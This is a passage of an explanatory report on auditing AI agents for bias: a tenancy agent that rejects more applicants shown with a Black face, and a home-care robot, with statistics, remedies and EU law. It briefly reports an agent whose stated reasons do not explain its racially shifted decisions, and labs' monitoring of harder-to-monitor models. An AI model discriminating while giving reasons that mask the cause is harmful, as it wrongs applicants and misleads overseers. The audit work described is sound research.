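### Reading the reasons and writing the report

The auditor reads the agent's chain of thought for the 24 applications that it rejected only when they showed a Black face. The agent cites a short rental history in 15 of them and a low income in the other 9. These statements are accurate, but the same facts were on the page when the agent kept the application, so they can't by themselves explain why its decision changed. If the agent had written that some applicants looked unreliable, the auditor would also have tested how many such cases a text monitor could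 catch.

The report should state that, in these 600 pairs, changing the face from White to Black raised rejections by three points, with an interval of 1.2 to 4.8. It should name the model version, screenshot resolution, instructions and image editor, and list the traits for which the auditor found no clear effect. The agency should stop automatic rejections and have staff review past ones without the photos. It should also repeat the audit after a model update or a change in screenshot resolution, since either can alter what the encoder represents.

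### Changes for a home-care robot

The robot's auditor needs matched scenes instead of matched portraits. These should be mostly simulated, with physical tests to check whether the results hold for real people. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a probe's training and test sets should contain different people and different recordings. The auditor should intervene while the simulated robot is moving, because a change in its first planned movement may disappear later.

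A distance can require far fewer pairs than a rejection rate. If σ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and Δ is the smallest average difference that matters, then

n ≈ 7.84 × (σ / Δ)²

With σ = 5 cm and Δ = 2 cm, 49 pairs are enough to compare the gap the arm leaves for two groups.

Measuring the risk of rare injuries takes much larger tests. If a robot touches nobody in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its contact rate is about 3/n. Showing that contact happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without contact, mostly in simulation. A physical test should stop immediately if any harmful contact occurs.

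*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers a good way to score such runs. A robot passes a step only if it completes the physical task, coordinates with the person as planned, and avoids touching the person or anything the person is holding. Training on demonstrations with a person present may also help a robot that ignores people. Robots trained this way generally succeeded more often than robots trained without a person, with the largest gains when the person and the robot worked side by side. But the same person took part in all the trials for each condition, so an audit of unequal treatment would need more people.

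### Using a probe as a running monitor

A developer could also run a probe while the robot works, for example to detect that a resident has fallen. Suppose the probe detects 95% of falls, gives a false alarm in 1% of other room checks, and a resident has fallen in 1 of every 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks:

- 100 involve a fall, and the probe detects 95 of them.
- 99,900 don't, and the probe gives a false alarm in 999 of them.

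Only 95 of 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are right. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of them right.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the robot does after an alarm. If it only asks whether the resident is all right, ten false alarms for each real fall may be acceptable. If it calls an ambulance, the developer needs a second check that tends to make different mistakes. The developer should measure both rates in the homes where the robot works, because a probe may do worse there than on its test images.

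The letting agency could submit 20 matched pairs of test applications every week. This would be more useful than continuously running a probe for race, which wouldn't show whether race had changed a score. Collecting the 440 pairs needed to detect a three-point change would take 22 weeks, but the check would detect a large change much sooner.

### What the remedies cost

Removing the whole photo is probably the best remedy for the tenancy agent. Niccoli and colleagues found that the effect of a person's apparent race wasn't limited to the face, so clothing and visible skin may still affect the result if only the face is blurred.

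Removing information from a whole screen reduces task performance more. In *PriMobiBench* (2026), coarse masking reduced one phone agent's action consistency, a measure of task performance, from 0.807 to 0.533. Masking selected elements reduced it by roughly 15–20% across agents. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) reports that agents completed fewer tasks even with access to the private information they needed, largely because the detector missed some private content and masked too much elsewhere. A profile photo in a fixed place is easier to mask than private content that can appear anywhere.

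How much performance a robot loses when faces are hidden probably depends on the task. A robot may not need to see a person's face to avoid their arms or follow a pointing gesture, but it might need to see the face to recognise distress.

Lowering camera resolution hides more than the face, but it conflicts with safety. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 149 people about images from a moving robot. When the robot was more than three metres away, people most often chose 32 × 32 pixels as low enough to remove private information. When it was less than half a metre away, they shifted to 16 × 16 or 8 × 8. At that distance a robot's arm can hit someone, and a 16 × 16 image has only as many pixels as one patch in Gemma 4.

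A developer can also hide traits by randomising them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, did this with written profiles rather than faces. Three OpenAI models had to choose which of two staff members should receive a confidential document from a delivery robot, and they consistently chose Mary, a 55-year-old American, over Tom, a 25-year-old Asian. When the researchers randomly changed the names, ages and races in the profiles, the choices became more even.

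Suppose a profile keeps its true name 70% of the time and gets the other name 30% of the time. A choice based only on the name can then be at most 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as likely for one person as for the other. If three traits are randomised separately the same way, the limit rises to (0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 13, so strong protection requires probabilities close to 50%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that randomising traits could harm decisions that need the information, such as clinical ones. Their task had no right answer, so it doesn't show the size of that harm.

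Steering changes how the model processes the photo but leaves the photo in place. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, showed models photos of a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked which one to hire. For each occupation, their bias score is the absolute difference between the percentage of choices that follow the gender stereotype and the percentage that go against it. A split of 62% to 38% scores 24 points. They then average these scores across occupations.

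Their method changes a vector h in the language model to

h + λ(a ⊙ h + b)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and λ sets the strength. Reinforcement learning chooses a and b by penalising whichever gender pattern the model follows most often in each occupation. The table gives results in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. "Clear cases" are pairs in which only one person has the requested occupation, and the last column is a general test of image understanding:

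| Task | Strength λ | Bias | Accuracy on clear cases | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to hire | 0 | 23.9 | 95.5 | 46.0 |
| Choosing whom to hire | 0.4 | 13.4 | 95.3 | 46.1 |
| Choosing whom to hire | 1.0 | 9.1 | 94.2 | 43.7 |
| Identifying an occupation | 0 | 25.8 | 96.5 | 46.0 |
| Identifying an occupation | 0.2 | 15.4 | 95.7 | 44.9 |
| Identifying an occupation | 1.0 | 8.7 | 80.0 | 37.7 |

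Moderate steering reduced accuracy only slightly in both tasks, but full steering cut it by more than 16 points when the model had to identify an occupation. Telling the model to be unbiased reduced accuracy less but raised its hiring bias from 23.9% to 26.9%. The study also shows why an auditor should examine occupations separately. Gemma 3 12B had an overall stereotype gap of only 0.8% in hiring, but its average bias within occupations was 36.7%, because opposite preferences cancelled out in the overall figure.

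The method rewards balanced choices, so the steered model may still use gender. It changes the language model rather than the visual encoder, and the team tested it with only two genders. The letting agency would have to train and test a separate version for race.

Removing a direction or feature is more targeted but can be incomplete. In the tenancy audit, erasing the race direction left a gap of 0.9 points. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* tested a related shortcut on text-steerable encoders, removing four gender and race directions from the vectors for words, and found that this didn't fix the bias. Erasure can also remove information correlated with the trait, so the auditor would have to recheck all applicants' scores.

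The last option is to keep the concept and restrict what the agent can do with it. The letting agency could have the agent copy each applicant's income and rental history into a form, and use an ordinary program to calculate the score. Staff would check any rejection without seeing the photo. This takes staff time but makes the photo much less likely to affect the result. *CAPED* (2026) describes a similar restriction for phone agents. If an agent tries to act on a masked part of the screen, the system can ask the user for permission to reveal it, and it records the request. The paper mainly tests the automatic masking, so it provides little evidence on how well people decide whether to give permission.

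### What access the auditor needs

The tenancy auditor could run every test because the model's weights were available. Other auditors have less to work with:

| Access | Tests it allows |
|---|---|
| The finished product | Matched images, counts of actions, any reasoning the product displays |
| The model's output probabilities | Detecting shifts too small to change an action |
| The model's weights | Probes, sparse autoencoders, token swaps, erasure and steering |
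| Weights from before and after training | Checking whether training strengthened a concept |

A developer that won't release its weights can run an outside auditor's code on its own computers and return the results. The auditor then has to trust that the developer tested the model its customers use.

System cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models, are a poor substitute for this access. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* described how the company examined early use of its image model in 2023, with particular attention to images of children and to questions about the feelings or health of people in photos. The company also studied requests to identify people. This is evidence about requests and risks, but it doesn't establish which concepts the encoder represented.

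OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company now monitors all external tool-using deployments for misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. It also reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of alignment and hacking ability. These results matter for monitoring in general, but an outsider can't use them to work out whether a face affects a decision, and still has to test the product with matched images.

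### European rules on emotions, categories and test data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* summarises examples from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Pain and fatigue count as physical states rather than emotions, and a call centre may track customers' emotions by voice without breaking the ban. A tenancy agent that judged applicants' moods would therefore probably fall outside the ban, but a robot that inferred a carer's mood in a care home could fall within it, because the home is a workplace for its staff.

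The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals and infer certain sensitive traits, including race, religion and sexual orientation, but not age, gender or disability. Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by sensitive traits can count as high-risk when the Act doesn't ban them, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed many of these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation also moved machinery, which can include robots, largely out of the Act's direct scope. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

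The same regulation added Article 4a, which matters most to an auditor. Data protection law specially protects data about race, health, religion and sexual orientation, among other things. Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, if the bias could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The letting agency could therefore qualify even if its agent isn't high-risk, though the extended permission doesn't oblige anyone to test for bias.

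The agency may use sensitive data only if it can't find and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic data, so the auditor should start with matched images of invented people. The agency must also restrict and document access, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Other parties must not receive or access the data, so an outside auditor may have to write the test and let the agency run it on real applicants' records.

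### Whether an unspoken concept counts as inference

Suppose a probe can separate happy-looking applicants from unhappy-looking ones, but the agent never mentions anyone's mood. It is unclear whether the agent has inferred an emotion in the legal sense. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, the Commission's guidelines don't count identifying a smile as emotion recognition, but they do count concluding that the person is happy. Vectors are hard to classify this way because the same direction may represent both the shape of a mouth and the emotion people associate with it.

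The Act's definition is one reason to answer no. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* quotes it as covering systems "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions". The agency's purpose is to choose tenants, and the emotion label appears only when the auditor trains a probe on labelled photos. Future of Privacy Forum also discusses systems that can infer emotions alongside their main purpose, such as a meeting transcription tool, but the tenancy agent doesn't label anyone's emotions.

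The case for calling it inference is stronger if the agent uses the concept. If erasing apparent happiness changes an applicant's score, the agent is treating people differently according to how happy they look, much as it would if it had written "this person seems unhappy". If a rule covered only written conclusions, a developer could avoid it by training the agent not to write them. A rule that counted every decodable concept would be too broad, because it could cover almost any general visual encoder.

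Whatever the answer, the EU's Race Equality Directive prohibits racial discrimination in access to housing, so the agency can be liable for rejecting more applicants because they are Black, however its agent represents race. The answer matters more for the audit's own tools. A probe that labelled the race of every real applicant would be closer to the banned form of biometric categorisation than the encoder it was monitoring, so the auditor should use the probe only on test images unless a lawyer confirms that wider use is legal.
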